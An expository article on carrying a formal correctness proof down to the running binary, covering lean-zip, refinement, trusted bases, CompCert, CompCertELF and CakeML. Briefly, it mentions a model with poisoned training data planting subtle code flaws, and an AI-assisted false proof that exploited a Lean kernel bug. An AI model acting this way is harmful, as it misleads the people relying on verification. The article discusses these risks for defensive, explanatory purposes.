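# Confirming that the program you run is the one that was proved correct

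## What has to match for a proof to apply to a running program?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, on every input. The proof is written in a notation exact enough for another program, the proof checker, to accept or reject each step. The proof is about the program's text, or the mathematical function that the text defines, but the user runs a file of machine instructions. Several other programs made that file from the text, and people the user doesn't know often delivered it. The proof applies to the file only if the file's behaviour matches the text.

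A small, well-documented example is lean-zip, a data-compression library written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof system. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, describes how the library was made. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, had the AI model Claude convert zlib, a widely used C library, into Lean with minimal human guidance. Claude wrote a readable version of the compression format, got it to pass zlib's existing tests, and then proved theorems about it.

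In February 2026, the main theorem stated that compressing any data shorter than 1,073,741,824 bytes (one gibibyte), at any compression level, and then decompressing the result gives back exactly the original data. The size limit bounds the "fuel" that Claude used in constructing the proof. Lean needs assurance that a function stops, and fuel, a counter that runs down as the function works, is one way to give it. De Moura thought a human engineer would probably have got rid of the limit. By June it was gone, and the theorem as given in a talk from Lean (2026) instead requires the data to fit within a maximum output size that the caller gives to the decompressor.

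Either version covers less than the claim that lean-zip works. The theorem is only about decompressing data that lean-zip itself compressed, so it does not apply to a damaged or hostile file from elsewhere. Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it, though whether a specification requires enough is a separate problem.

### From the proved text to a process

Lean's kernel checks the definitions and proofs in lean-zip's source, and a separate program, the compiler, translates the definitions into a form a computer can run. Slides from a 2022 talk on Lean show the same internal term going to both programs. The compiler turns the term into an intermediate code and then into C, and clang, an ordinary C compiler, turns the C into an executable file. The kernel does not check the C or the machine instructions.

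From the C code onwards, the steps are the same as for most software. The C compiler produces assembly, a readable form of the processor's instructions. An assembler encodes the assembly as numbers. A linker joins the resulting pieces to library code and fills in the addresses they use to refer to one another. Its output is the binary, the file that people ship and run. When a user starts the program, the loader, a part of the operating system, places the binary in memory, attaches any shared libraries it lists, and starts it as a process. Because shared libraries are separate files, two users with identical binaries may be running partly different code.

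People check whether two binaries are identical by comparing their digests. A digest is a short, fixed-length value that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. In practice, then, the digest identifies the file's exact bytes, but not where they came from or what they do.

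A lean-zip binary also contains code that no theorem covers. This includes the module that opens ZIP archives and Lean's runtime, which is C and C++ code that allocates memory and reads files for every Lean program. The library also offers bindings to the original C zlib as an alternative to its own implementation. A program that calls those bindings runs the old C code, which the proof doesn't cover.

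In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan tested this unproved surrounding code and described the result in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* on kirancodes.me. He removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip so that a Claude agent would not give up early on learning that the code was verified, and he removed the C bindings too. The agent then attacked what was left with 16 fuzzers (programs that feed a target huge numbers of altered inputs), which ran for about 19 hours and made 105,823,818 executions. They found no memory error in the C that Lean had generated from the library. They did find two faults, and a crafted 156-byte ZIP file can trigger either one.

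The archive module takes the size of the compressed data from the file's header and asks the runtime to read that many bytes, without comparing the figure with the file's real length. If the header claims several exabytes, the process runs out of memory and crashes. If it claims the largest number that 64 bits can hold, something worse happens. The runtime adds 24 bytes of bookkeeping to the request, the sum wraps around, and

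(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 23 (mod 2⁶⁴),

so the runtime reserves about 23 bytes and then reads the file into that space with an allowance of 2⁶⁴ − 1. This is a heap buffer overflow, a classic route to taking over a program, and it was present in every version of Lean 4 up to then. Release notes from Lean (2026), dated 14 April, confirm the overflow and list the fix.

The sanitizers and other tools that Gopinathan lists detect crashes, memory errors and undefined behaviour (operations for which the C standard sets no requirements). He found none of these in the proved code, which is good evidence that it has none. It is weaker evidence that the compiled code computes the right bytes, which is what the theorem is about.

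### Refinement

The relation that would carry the theorem down to the binary is refinement. Write Beh(P) for the set of behaviours of a program P, where one behaviour is a record of everything an observer can see in one run: the inputs, the outputs, whether the program finishes or crashes. A binary refines its source when

Beh(binary) ⊆ Beh(source).

In words, everything the binary can do is something the source allows. Now suppose that a proof has shown every behaviour of the source to have some property φ. Then:

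1. Any behaviour b in Beh(binary) is also in Beh(source), by refinement.
2. Every behaviour in Beh(source) has φ, by the proof about the source, so b has φ.

The relation is inclusion rather than equality because languages can permit more than one behaviour for the same program. C, for example, does not fix the order in which a program evaluates the arguments of a function call, so the same C source code may have several permitted behaviours, and a compiler may pick any of them.

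Inclusion is also transitive, so if Beh(binary) ⊆ Beh(assembly), Beh(assembly) ⊆ Beh(C) and Beh(C) ⊆ Beh(Lean source), then Beh(binary) ⊆ Beh(Lean source). Different people can establish these three inclusions by different methods, but the conclusion doesn't follow if any of them is missing. lean-zip's round-trip theorem establishes none of them.

Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, give a worked example from Ethereum, a blockchain whose programs run as low-level bytecode. Using only a high-level specification of a token contract, they proved that the total supply always equals the sum of all balances. They then used a refinement proof to transfer this property to the bytecode. The high-level specification does not appear in the resulting theorem.

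Their definition of refinement makes two allowances that almost any practical definition needs. Return values have to agree only up to a fixed encoding, because the two levels store data differently. Runs that exhaust their budget of "gas", Ethereum's charge for computation, are exempt. The counterpart on an ordinary computer is running out of memory, which the round-trip theorem doesn't account for but which may well happen to a real lean-zip process.

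The two-line argument works on one behaviour at a time, so it preserves "no run ever outputs a wrong byte" but not every claim about secrecy. Suppose the source allows any number as output, and the binary always outputs the user's password read as a number. The source allows each of these outputs, but the binary still reveals the password. Refinement also doesn't preserve anything that the definition of a behaviour omits. De Moura gives the example of an encryption library with a branch that depends on bits of the secret key, so that the running time leaks the key. If Beh does not record time, a binary that leaks the key this way can still refine a source with no such branch. Undefined behaviour is a separate problem. Once a C program writes outside an array, every behaviour is allowed from then on, so the inclusion holds for that run but guarantees nothing. Lean's compiler therefore has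 to give clang C code that avoids such actions.

### What the proof leaves to trust

The trusted base of a guarantee is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. Its size depends on the guarantee. In *Why Lean?*, de Moura (2026) said that people need to trust only Lean's small kernel, and that several independent kernels exist. This is close to right for the theorem, provided somebody has also read the statement and its definitions. A guarantee about a running copy of lean-zip also requires trusting Lean's compiler, the runtime, clang, the assembler and linker, the system libraries, the loader, the operating system and the processor.

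In the forum thread *Lean's TCB for executable programs*, Rute (2023) summed up a discussion among users of Lean and of Coq, an older proof system now named Rocq. He wrote that the Coq side aimed more at a fully verified chain of tools, while the Lean side aimed more at letting people write and run verified programs quickly, which meant a larger trusted computing base (TCB).

Which tools have to be trusted depends on how the program gets from text to machine code. SampCert, a Lean library of random samplers that Amazon uses to protect privacy in data analysis, bypasses Lean's compiler. According to the June talk on Lean, a custom extractor produces the deployed code, so users trust the extractor instead. For Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt, engineers write Rust, and a tool named Aeneas translates it into Lean for the proofs. The shipped code comes from the Rust, so both Aeneas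 and the Rust compiler have to be trusted. Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that proving theorems about the finished machine code removes the need to trust the compiler. Such a proof requires a correct formal model of the processor's instructions.

The proof checker has to be correct in every case, and it has failed. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous question about whole numbers. The forum user skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account that Kumar made it with AI assistance and that it relied on a bug in the kernel, Lean's proof checker. According to the release notes for 28 July from Lean (2026), a malicious program could trick the kernel into accepting a proof of anything. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have that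 bug, but Lean's release notes record another case in which it accepted the bogus proof. A second checker therefore helps but does not guarantee that a proof is valid.

### Three questions, and who might be at fault

Getting from a theorem to a process involves three separate questions, and people often run them together.

1. Does the machine code satisfy the specification? For lean-zip, this means getting from a theorem about Lean functions to the instructions that come out of clang.
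2. Is the file in hand that machine code? Comparing digests answers this only if somebody has reliably tied a digest to the proof, or to the source and the build.
3. Is that file what is running, under the conditions that the theorem assumes? The conditions include the limit on data size, and also an operating system and processor that behave as expected. If the program runs on somebody else's server, the user cannot even inspect the file.

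Versions complicate all three. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, reports that AI agents have kept optimising lean-zip, with Lean rechecking the proof after each change. After this work, it compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds in one benchmark, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust implementation. Any claim that lean-zip is proved correct therefore applies only to one revision of the source, and a user's package may come from another.

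The author may be careless or hostile, or may be an AI that somebody has tampered with. De Moura warns that an attacker who poisons a model's training data could plant subtle flaws in whatever it writes. Proof protects against this unusually well because the checker examines the argument, not the author's reputation. A dishonest author could still attack the checker, hide the flaw in code that has no theorem (lean-zip's archive module had none), or prove something other than what readers suppose. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero. Lean would reject any proof of that statement, but it would accept a valid proof of a misstatement that happened to be true. The same post advises compiling AI-generated proofs in a sandbox, since the code might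 in theory delete the reader's files.

A compiler bug can turn correct source into wrong instructions. A malicious build server can use the right source, proof and compiler but still add something to the binary it ships. A malicious distributor can replace the finished file, perhaps for only a few chosen users. Comparing digests exposes the replacement if the user got the digest through a channel the distributor doesn't control. Otherwise, the distributor can replace the digest too.

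None of these last three has to affect the proof. Someone who completely distrusts Claude can recheck the lean-zip theorem and trust it as far as they trust the kernel and their own reading of the statement. But if they then download a prebuilt lean-zip binary, the recheck is no evidence about that file. The round-trip theorem is about Lean functions and contains none of the binary's bytes, so the recheck would pass even if the wrong file were on the disk.

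## What does a verified compiler guarantee?

One of the inclusions still unproved for lean-zip is Beh(assembly) ⊆ Beh(C), which covers clang's translation of C to assembly. A verified compiler comes with a machine-checked proof that this inclusion holds for every program it accepts, so its users don't have to prove it for each new program.

The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute INRIA began around 2004. It handles almost all of C and produces assembly for PowerPC, ARM, x86 and RISC-V processors. They wrote most of it in the programming language built into Rocq, so that they could use Rocq to prove things about the compiler's code. Rocq "extracts" that code into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, and the OCaml compiler produces the program that users run.

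### The semantic preservation theorem

Leroy (2009), in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, models the compiler as a function Comp. Given a source program S, it returns either OK(A), where A is assembly code, or Error. He calls S safe if none of its possible runs "goes wrong", for example by reading outside an array. The theorem is then:

If Comp(S) = OK(A) and S is safe, then Beh(A) ⊆ Beh(S).

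If the compiler produces code A for a program S that has no undefined behaviour, then A refines S. Since no behaviour of S goes wrong, no behaviour of A does either.

CompCert's manual excludes running time and memory use from its definition of behaviour. So a key can still leak through timing, as in de Moura's example. The compiled program can also run out of memory, which never happens in CompCert's model of C, where memory is unlimited.

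A weaker guarantee would require only that the compiled code satisfy whatever specification the source satisfies. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) gives the example of a program that is supposed to print a prime number. If the source prints 7 and the compiled code prints 11, the compiled code still meets the specification, but the compiler has changed the program's output. CompCert's theorem rules this out. The theorem does not depend on any particular specification, so one proof covers all of them.

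The 2009 theorem applies only if S cannot go wrong. The manual now states a slightly stronger guarantee, that the behaviour of A "improves on" one that S allows, meaning that it may replace undefined behaviour with defined behaviour. But the replacement can be anything, including a jump to an arbitrary address.

The theorem also guarantees nothing when the compiler returns Error. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would count as verified, although it would be useless. The theorem rules out silently wrong code, but people have to try CompCert to find out whether it accepts the programs they care about.

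### Two small programs

Suppose somebody wants to be sure that this program always reads one character and then exits with code 0.

```c
#include <stdio.h>

int main(void)
{
  int t[2];
  int c = getchar();
  t[0] = c;
  t[1] = c;
  return t[0] - t[1];
}
```

The argument at source level is short. Both writes are inside the array, both elements end up equal to c, and c − c is 0 without overflow. So S is safe, and each of its behaviours is one call to `getchar` followed by exit code 0. By the theorem, the same is true of the assembly. Nobody needs to find out whether the compiler kept the array in memory, moved it into registers or worked out the 0 in advance. (The theorem records the call to `getchar` as an event, and the code inside the C library is somebody else's responsibility.)

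AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert*, a page by the German company that sells the compiler, gives an example where this reasoning fails:

```c
int main(void)
{
  int t[2];
  t[2] = 1;
  return 0;
}
```

The array has elements 0 and 1, so the write is out of bounds. In CompCert's model, memory consists of separate blocks with fixed bounds, and a store outside a block fails, so the source program goes wrong at that line. A careless reader might miss this and "prove" that the program exits with 0, because the return value doesn't depend on the array.

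AbsInt describes three things that could happen to the compiled program, all of which the theorem allows. The write might land in unused padding, and the program would end normally. It might overwrite `main`'s return address, and the processor would then continue from address 1 with unpredictable effects. Or the compiler might delete the write because nothing reads the array.

Users of CompCert therefore still have to show that their source code has no undefined behaviour. They can prove this or use a sound static analyser, a tool that reports every possible run-time error but also raises some false alarms. AbsInt sells one called Astrée.

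### From C to assembly

CompCert translates C to assembly in small steps, each with its own proof. Its manual lists 15 passes and 8 intermediate languages. Each intermediate language has a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what its programs do. The table shows the compiler as Leroy described it in 2009, when the verified part started from Clight, a large subset of C.

| Step | What the compiler does |
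|---|---|
| Clight to C#minor | Makes type conversions, memory accesses and address calculations explicit; simplifies loops |
| C#minor to Cminor | Takes simple variables out of memory if the program never uses their addresses |
| Cminor to CminorSel | Picks combined instructions that the processor offers |
| CminorSel to RTL | Builds a graph of simple instructions over an unlimited supply of temporaries; most optimisation happens here |
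| RTL to LTL | Assigns each temporary to a hardware register or a stack slot |
| LTL to Linear | Flattens the graph into a list; adds the moves that stack slots and function calls need |
| Linear to Mach | Fixes the layout of each function's stack frame |
| Mach to assembly | Expands what is left into the processor's instructions |

Leroy says that the compiler itself is unremarkable and uses textbook techniques from the early 1990s. The effort went into the correctness proof, which made up 76% of the Rocq development in 2009. Compilation algorithms made up about 14%, and language definitions 10%. The development then had 42,000 lines and had taken about three person-years. AbsInt's later figures are 100,000 lines and six person-years.

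### Proving one pass

Register allocation, the step from RTL to LTL, shows how such a proof works. Take a function with three temporaries:

1. x = a + 1
2. y = x × 2
3. return y

The program never needs two of these values at once, so the allocator can put all of them in one register, say r3. If a starts at 5, then after instruction 1 the original program has a = 5 and x = 6, while r3 contains 6. After instruction 2 the original also has y = 12, and r3 contains 12.

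The proof needs a relation, written ~, between states of the original program and states of the transformed one. The obvious choice is that every temporary equals the contents of its register. But this fails after instruction 1, because a is 5 and r3 is 6. The way out is that a is dead by then, meaning that the program will not read it again. So Leroy requires equality only for live temporaries. If R(r) is the value of temporary r, φ(r) is the place assigned to it, and R′ gives the contents of those places, the condition is

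R(r) = R′(φ(r)) for every r that is live at the current point.

The two programs must also be at the same point in the code and have the same memory. Leroy then proves a simulation diagram:

If s₁ ~ s₁′ and the original program steps from s₁ to s₂ with input/output t, then the transformed program can step from s₁′ to some s₂′ with the same t, and s₂ ~ s₂′.

Proving this requires a case for each kind of RTL instruction. The starting states are related, so by induction the two programs' states remain related for as long as they run, and the programs perform the same input and output. If they finish, they return the same exit code.

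The simulation shows that the transformed program can do whatever the original does, but refinement requires that the original can do whatever the transformed program does. This follows for safe source programs because the assembly code is deterministic, so it has exactly one behaviour for given inputs. If a safe source program has behaviour B, the simulation shows that the assembly code has B too, and it can therefore have no other.

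Many passes don't match steps one for one. Some delete instructions, so the original program may take a step while the transformed program takes none. Allowing this without limit would be unsound, because the original could loop forever with no observable effect while the transformed program did nothing. Leroy therefore requires a measure on the original's states that decreases each time the original steps alone. The measure can't decrease forever, so the transformed program must eventually take a step.

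Once every pass has its proof, combining them is easy, since inclusion is transitive.

### Using a helper that nobody has proved correct

Choosing the registers well is harder than justifying the choice. The compiler draws a graph with an edge between any two temporaries that are live at the same time, and then has to "colour" it with registers so that neighbours get different ones. The 2009 version did this with a standard heuristic, written directly in OCaml, that had no proof. A checker written and proved correct in Rocq then inspected the answer. It tested three conditions:

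- Two temporaries that conflict have different places.
- No temporary has a hardware register that it conflicts with.
- Integers have places for integers, and floating-point numbers have places for floating-point numbers.

If any test fails, compilation stops. A bug in the heuristic can therefore make compilation fail or produce slower code, but it cannot let an incorrect colouring through. The same approach works for a whole compiler. Suppose somebody has proved that Validate(S, A) = true implies that A preserves the behaviour of S. Then a program that runs any compiler, checks the output with Validate, and stops with an error if Validate returns false is a verified compiler, regardless of who wrote the unproved part or how it works.

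This leaves a small gap. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, note that Rocq treats the helper as a mathematical function, which always returns the same output for the same input, but OCaml code need not behave that way. They built a toy program that calls a counter twice and compares the results. The results can be proved equal in Rocq, but they differ when the program runs. This could cause a wrong compilation only if CompCert called a helper twice with the same input and relied on the answers agreeing. Monniaux and Boulmé think this is unlikely but not obviously impossible.

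### Testing the claim with random programs

The best early test of CompCert came from a broader search for compiler bugs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, which generates random C programs that each print a checksum of their global variables. The testers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the resulting executables and compared the checksums. A compiler that disagreed with the majority was probably wrong.

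This only works if each program has a single correct output. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose. Csmith has to avoid all undefined behaviour, and either avoid unspecified behaviour or make sure that the compiler's choice doesn't affect the output, and most of its 40,000 lines exist to do this.

Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the project that includes clang. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another.

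Version 1.6 of CompCert, a verified C compiler, miscompiled a function for PowerPC that returns `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is 0 or 1, so the function should always return 1, but the compiled version returned 0, as if the comparison had been unsigned. This bug and five like it were in a part of the front end that had no proof.

Two more bugs were in the model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction that moved the stack pointer by −44,432, which doesn't fit in the instruction's 16-bit field. The model didn't include this limit, so the proof succeeded. The assembler rejected the instruction, and no wrong binary resulted.

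Yang and colleagues found optimiser bugs in every compiler they tested except CompCert. By early 2011, after about six CPU-years of trying, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find a wrong-code error. This is strong evidence for the correctness of the parts of CompCert that Csmith exercised, but Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic, strings, unions, recursion, function pointers or dynamic memory allocation.

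Ordinary compilers usually produce correct code. In a run of a million random programs, LLVM's wrong-code rate was 7.5% for version 2.4 and 0.0002% for version 2.8, after many fixes that Csmith had prompted.

The CompCert team responded by extending the proof. Leroy moved C's implicit integer conversions into the verified part, partly because of the bug reports. According to CompCert's news page, a verified parser followed in 2014, a verified type checker in 2015, a formal treatment of separately compiled files in 2016, and verified bit fields (struct members only a few bits wide) in 2021.

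### What CompCert's users still trust

Monniaux and Boulmé examined everything outside the proof that could still lead to wrong code, in both the official compiler and two research forks.

A C program starts as text, but CompCert's theorem starts from an annotated form of the parsed program. The preprocessor and "elaboration", the step that produces this form, are unproved. One bug in this unproved part concerned scope. A program had a global three-byte array t, and `main` then declared, in a single line, its own four-byte t and an array s of size `sizeof(t)`. Under the C standard, s has four bytes, but CompCert gave it three. A program that went on to write to s[3] would be correct C, but its compiled version would write out of bounds without violating the theorem.

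More generally, CompCert's definition of C has to agree with the definition used in the source-level proof. Partly for this reason, the lead designer of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, prefers to check GCC's output instead.

In the middle are Rocq and OCaml. Rocq has had about one critical bug a year. Extraction throws away the proofs, prints the rest as OCaml, and sometimes has to insert casts that switch off OCaml's type checking. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no extraction bug that could make CompCert miscompile. As for Rocq itself, they think it very unlikely that somebody would hit a bug by accident and "prove" a false theorem about a compiler without noticing. That seems right for CompCert, whose developers have no wish to cheat, but it is an argument about accidents. A hostile author would look for such a bug on purpose, as the Collatz "disproof" in Lean shows. (Somebody could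 also tamper with the compiler's executable, which no proof about its source would reveal.)

Most of the bugs were in the code that turns CompCert's internal representation of assembly into text. The verified part of the compiler outputs a data structure, and unproved OCaml code prints it, with one case per instruction. The printer put the arguments of some fused multiply-add instructions in the wrong order. In one of the forks, it printed "nand" as "and". Both "nand" and "and" are valid instructions, so the assembler reported no error. Such bugs had gone unnoticed because programs rarely use the instructions involved.

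Unproved code also expands pseudo-instructions, which are single items, such as "copy this block of memory", that stand for several real instructions. On four architectures, an incorrect test in the code that expands memory copies let wrong code pass through compilation, assembly and linking without warning.

A subtler problem was that several of the assembly model's lists of "clobbered" registers, those that a pseudo-instruction overwrites, were incomplete. No wrong code resulted, because CompCert happened not to keep anything important in the missing registers. But somebody could have added a new optimisation, proved it correct against the faulty lists, and still had a compiler that produced wrong code.

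Code from other compilers relies on its own assumptions. For instance, when a 64-bit register holds a 32-bit value, platforms differ on what the upper half should contain. CompCert's values are too abstract to express what the upper half contains, so its developers have to keep the conventions consistent by hand.

None of the problems was in a verified part. Monniaux and Boulmé conclude that the most useful next step is to test the model of assembly, and the conventions around it, against real machines. They remark that academics tend to work on removing the need to trust extraction and axioms, where the audit turned up no bugs.

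### The assembler and the linker

CompCert's theorem covers compilation only as far as assembly code. To produce an executable, users supply their own assembler and linker, usually GCC's, and have to trust them.

AbsInt's answer is a tool called Valex, which compares CompCert's internal assembly with the finished executable. It disassembles each function that CompCert compiled and checks that the machine instructions match. It also checks that symbols refer to the same things throughout, and that variables have the right sizes and initial values and are in the right sections of the file. Because Valex starts from the internal data structure rather than the printed text, it should also catch printing mistakes like the one with "nand". Its result applies to one particular executable, which the theorem does not cover.

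According to AbsInt, Valex handles only statically linked PowerPC executables built with the Diab tools or an old version of the GCC tools. It does not check library code from elsewhere. Valex has no correctness proof of its own, so it adds confidence but does not extend the theorem. AbsInt still maintains it, and *CompCert Release 24.10* (2024) fixed a false alarm.

*CompCertELF* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) extends the proof itself by adding a verified assembler that produces object files in ELF, the standard format on Linux. An object file is the machine code for one source file, before linking. The theorem covers programs with several source files. If the sources link into a program P, and CompCertELF compiles each of them, then the object files link into a program that refines P.

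The hard part was that linking works differently at the two levels. CompCert treats a program as a set of named definitions in no particular order. A real linker joins blocks of bytes end to end, so order matters. Wang and colleagues added a step that only allows definitions to be reordered, and proved that linking before or after it gives equivalent results. The work took almost 23,000 lines of Rocq and a little more than one person-year.

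CompCertELF remains a research prototype. It targets 32-bit x86 and builds on CompCert 3.0.1, from 2017. Its verified linker handles a limited subset of ELF, so the benchmarks used the ordinary GNU linker to bring in the C library. Its object files are larger than the GNU assembler's, and most of the benchmark programs ran slightly slower. CakeML, a verified compiler for a different language, avoids an external assembler by generating machine code directly.

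### Speed, users and the state of CompCert in 2026

CompCert produces slightly slower code than ordinary compilers. In 2009 Leroy measured its code as 7% slower than GCC's at optimisation level 1 and 12% slower at level 2, on a small home-made set of benchmarks. The current manual reports a gap of about 10% with GCC 11 at level 1 on a 64-bit ARM processor, but gives no figure for the higher levels that many projects use. The slowdown is larger for programs with a lot of matrix arithmetic because CompCert does not yet optimise loops.

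This is acceptable in industries where the usual alternative is to switch optimisation off and review the assembly by hand. In 2017 the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen qualified CompCert for a nuclear-energy project, and AbsInt reports that this saved time and money. The Technical University of Munich uses CompCert for flight-control software, and Airbus uses it for undisclosed projects. CompCert is free for research use.

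The most significant adoption so far came in early 2026. Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* carries AbsInt's announcement that CompCert had been qualified for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 airliners, under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, and two related documents. For the first time, applicants can claim certification credit for critical avionics software because of the compiler they used. In practice, the semantic preservation theorem lets them replace some tests of the compiled code with formal verification of the C source.

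CompCert 3.16, from September 2025, added position-independent executables, which the loader can place anywhere in memory and which many systems now expect. The notes for *CompCert 3.17*, from February 2026, list fixes to the elaboration of `switch` statements, to compile-time arithmetic in the front end, and to memory addressing on 64-bit ARM. By the manual's estimate, about 90% of the compiler's algorithms have a proof. The remaining 10% includes elaboration, assembling and linking.

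For lean-zip, replacing clang with CompCert would establish at most one of the three missing inclusions, and only if the C that Lean generates has no undefined behaviour. The step from Lean to C would still have no proof. CompCert also could not compile all of Lean's runtime, because part of it is in C++.

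## How far down can a verified compiler carry the proof?

CakeML's correctness theorem extends to the bytes of the machine code, so it also covers the assembler, which CompCert's proof leaves out. CakeML is a functional programming language built on a large subset of Standard ML, and its developers have proved its compiler correct in HOL4. Myreen (2021), in *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems*, traces the project to a complaint he and Scott Owens had around 2012 that proof systems could turn a function into ML or Haskell code but gave users no theorem connecting the two. Lean users have the same complaint today about the step from lean-zip's functions to C.

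### From source text to bytes

*The Verified CakeML Compiler Backend* (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, 2019) describes a compiler function that takes the program's text as a string of characters. The parser and type checker have their own proofs, so there is no unproved step like the elaboration in which CompCert had its `sizeof` bug. A CakeML program that passes the type checker never goes wrong, so nobody has to prove separately that the source is free of undefined behaviour, a job that C leaves to the programmer.

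The 2019 version had 12 intermediate languages. These are the main stages:

| Language | What the compiler does before the next stage |
|---|---|
| CakeML source | Removes modules, numbers the data constructors, turns pattern matches into nested tests |
| ClosLang | Merges chains of one-argument calls; turns closures (functions packaged with the values they use) into plain data and code pointers |
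| BVL | Inlines small functions, works out constants, switches to an imperative style |
| DataLang | Decides how lists, numbers and other data look as bits in memory |
| WordLang | Picks instructions, allocates registers, lays out the stack |
| StackLang | Adds the garbage collector, turns stack accesses into memory accesses |
| LabLang | Encodes the program as machine code |

The compiler targeted x86-64, MIPS, RISC-V, and 32-bit and 64-bit ARM. Its last stage returns an error if a jump is too long for the instruction's offset field. CompCert's PowerPC model omitted a limit of this kind, so only the external assembler rejected the bad instruction.

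CakeML programs also need a runtime. A garbage collector reclaims memory the program no longer uses, and because CakeML integers have no maximum size, a "bignum" library handles those too big for a machine word. The compiler includes both in the program it compiles, and its correctness proof covers them. Lean's runtime, where Gopinathan found the heap overflow, does similar work but has not been proved correct.

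Some of this code is delicate. The last bit of a word is 1 if the word is a pointer to data, and 0 if it is a small integer or a pointer to code, so the garbage collector can use that bit to find the pointers it must follow. To add two integers, the program adds the words first, then uses a single test to catch both overflow and any operand that was a pointer to a bignum. Tan and colleagues designed the lower intermediate languages so that they could use such tricks and still prove them correct.

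### The theorem and its escape clause

Write Short(S) for the runs that do some initial part of what a run of S may do and then stop with an out-of-memory error. Simplified a little, the theorem is:

If compile(S) = B, S cannot go wrong, and machine state m has B correctly installed, then Beh(m) ⊆ Beh(S) ∪ Short(S).

For the program to be "correctly installed", its bytes must be in memory with the processor about to execute the first of them, certain registers must show which memory the program may use, and nothing else may write to that memory. Calls to outside code, such as the operating system's file functions, must also behave as the model assumes.

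The theorem includes Short(S) because CakeML's lists and integers can grow without limit, but a real machine's memory can't. This weakens the theorem so much that, as Tan and colleagues point out, a compiler whose output always ran out of memory immediately would satisfy it. They suggest that users try the compiler to see that it doesn't do this. That is reasonable for such an extreme case, but a program could still stop early on some large input that nobody tried. A compression tool might then leave an incomplete file, and its user would have to notice the error code.

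Myreen calls this an "irritating get-out clause". The project addresses it with a second semantics that measures memory use. Users can then prove that a particular program stays within a given amount of memory, and a further theorem shows that the bound also holds for the machine code. Proving the bound takes extra work for each program.

### Running the compiler inside the prover

CompCert's users have to trust the extraction of its code into OCaml. CakeML's developers avoid this by having HOL4 evaluate the compiler itself.

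For example, suppose double(x) = x + x. HOL4 can use the definition to replace double(3) with 3 + 3, and then replace 3 + 3 with 6. Each replacement is a logical inference, so the result is the theorem double(3) = 6, and nobody has to trust a compiled version of `double`. Evaluating a compiler in HOL4 works the same way but takes far more steps, and is much slower than running the compiler as an ordinary program.

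Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, go through the whole process for `wc`, a program that counts the words in its input:

1. They define in HOL4 what counting words means, as a relation between input and output.
2. A tool called the translator turns HOL4 functions into CakeML code and proves, for each one, that the code matches the function. (People write any remaining parts by hand and prove them correct separately.) The result is a theorem that the CakeML program terminates with an output that meets the specification.
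3. HOL4 evaluates the compiler on this program. The result is the theorem compile(`wc` program) = B, where B is a specific list of bytes.
4. HOL4 combines these two theorems with the compiler's correctness theorem. The conclusion is that a machine with B installed outputs the right number of words, unless it runs out of memory.

The final theorem contains B and the specification but not the compiler. A reader who knew nothing about the compiler could therefore check what had been proved, given the definition of word counting and the instruction-set model, which describes what each processor instruction does. Unlike with lean-zip's theorem, someone with a file could also compare its machine code with B.

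### A compiler that compiles itself

Evaluating the compiler in HOL4 is too slow for everyday use, so the CakeML team also produces an ordinary executable by compiling the compiler with itself. The compiler is a HOL4 function, so the translator can turn it into a CakeML program C and prove that C computes the same function. HOL4 then evaluates compile(C) to get a list of bytes, and step 4 gives a theorem that those bytes implement the compiler. This is called bootstrapping, and according to Myreen, CakeML was the first project to bootstrap a verified compiler entirely inside a proof system.

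The procedure isn't circular, because the justification for the new binary comes from HOL4's inferences, not from the binary itself. People who then compile with the binary get a slightly weaker guarantee than in step 3. They have a theorem about what the binary does on every input, but none about their own program's bytes, so they also rely on the binary having run correctly on their machine.

The proof does not cover the step that writes the file. A theorem is a data structure in HOL4's memory, and unproved code has to copy the list of bytes from it to the disk. This step is so simple that a bug is unlikely, but a malicious author could write a different file without affecting any theorem. On a conventional system, linking and loading follow, and Lööw and colleagues list the tools for both among the things that earlier CakeML work had to assume correct.

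### Down to the processor

Lööw and colleagues removed most of the remaining assumptions by building their own processor, Silver. It is a simple 32-bit design that finishes each instruction before starting the next. They proved that its circuit, written in the hardware language Verilog, implements its instruction set. They also wrote the system calls in Silver machine code and proved them correct, so that programs could run without an operating system.

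The theorem for `wc` now connects the specification to the circuit. It assumes that the input is no longer than about 5 MB, that the memory chip and other surrounding hardware behave as modelled, and that the compiled code, the system-call code and the input are in memory at the start. Under these assumptions, the processor eventually halts, having written an initial part of an output that meets the specification. If the exit code is 0, it has written all of that output.

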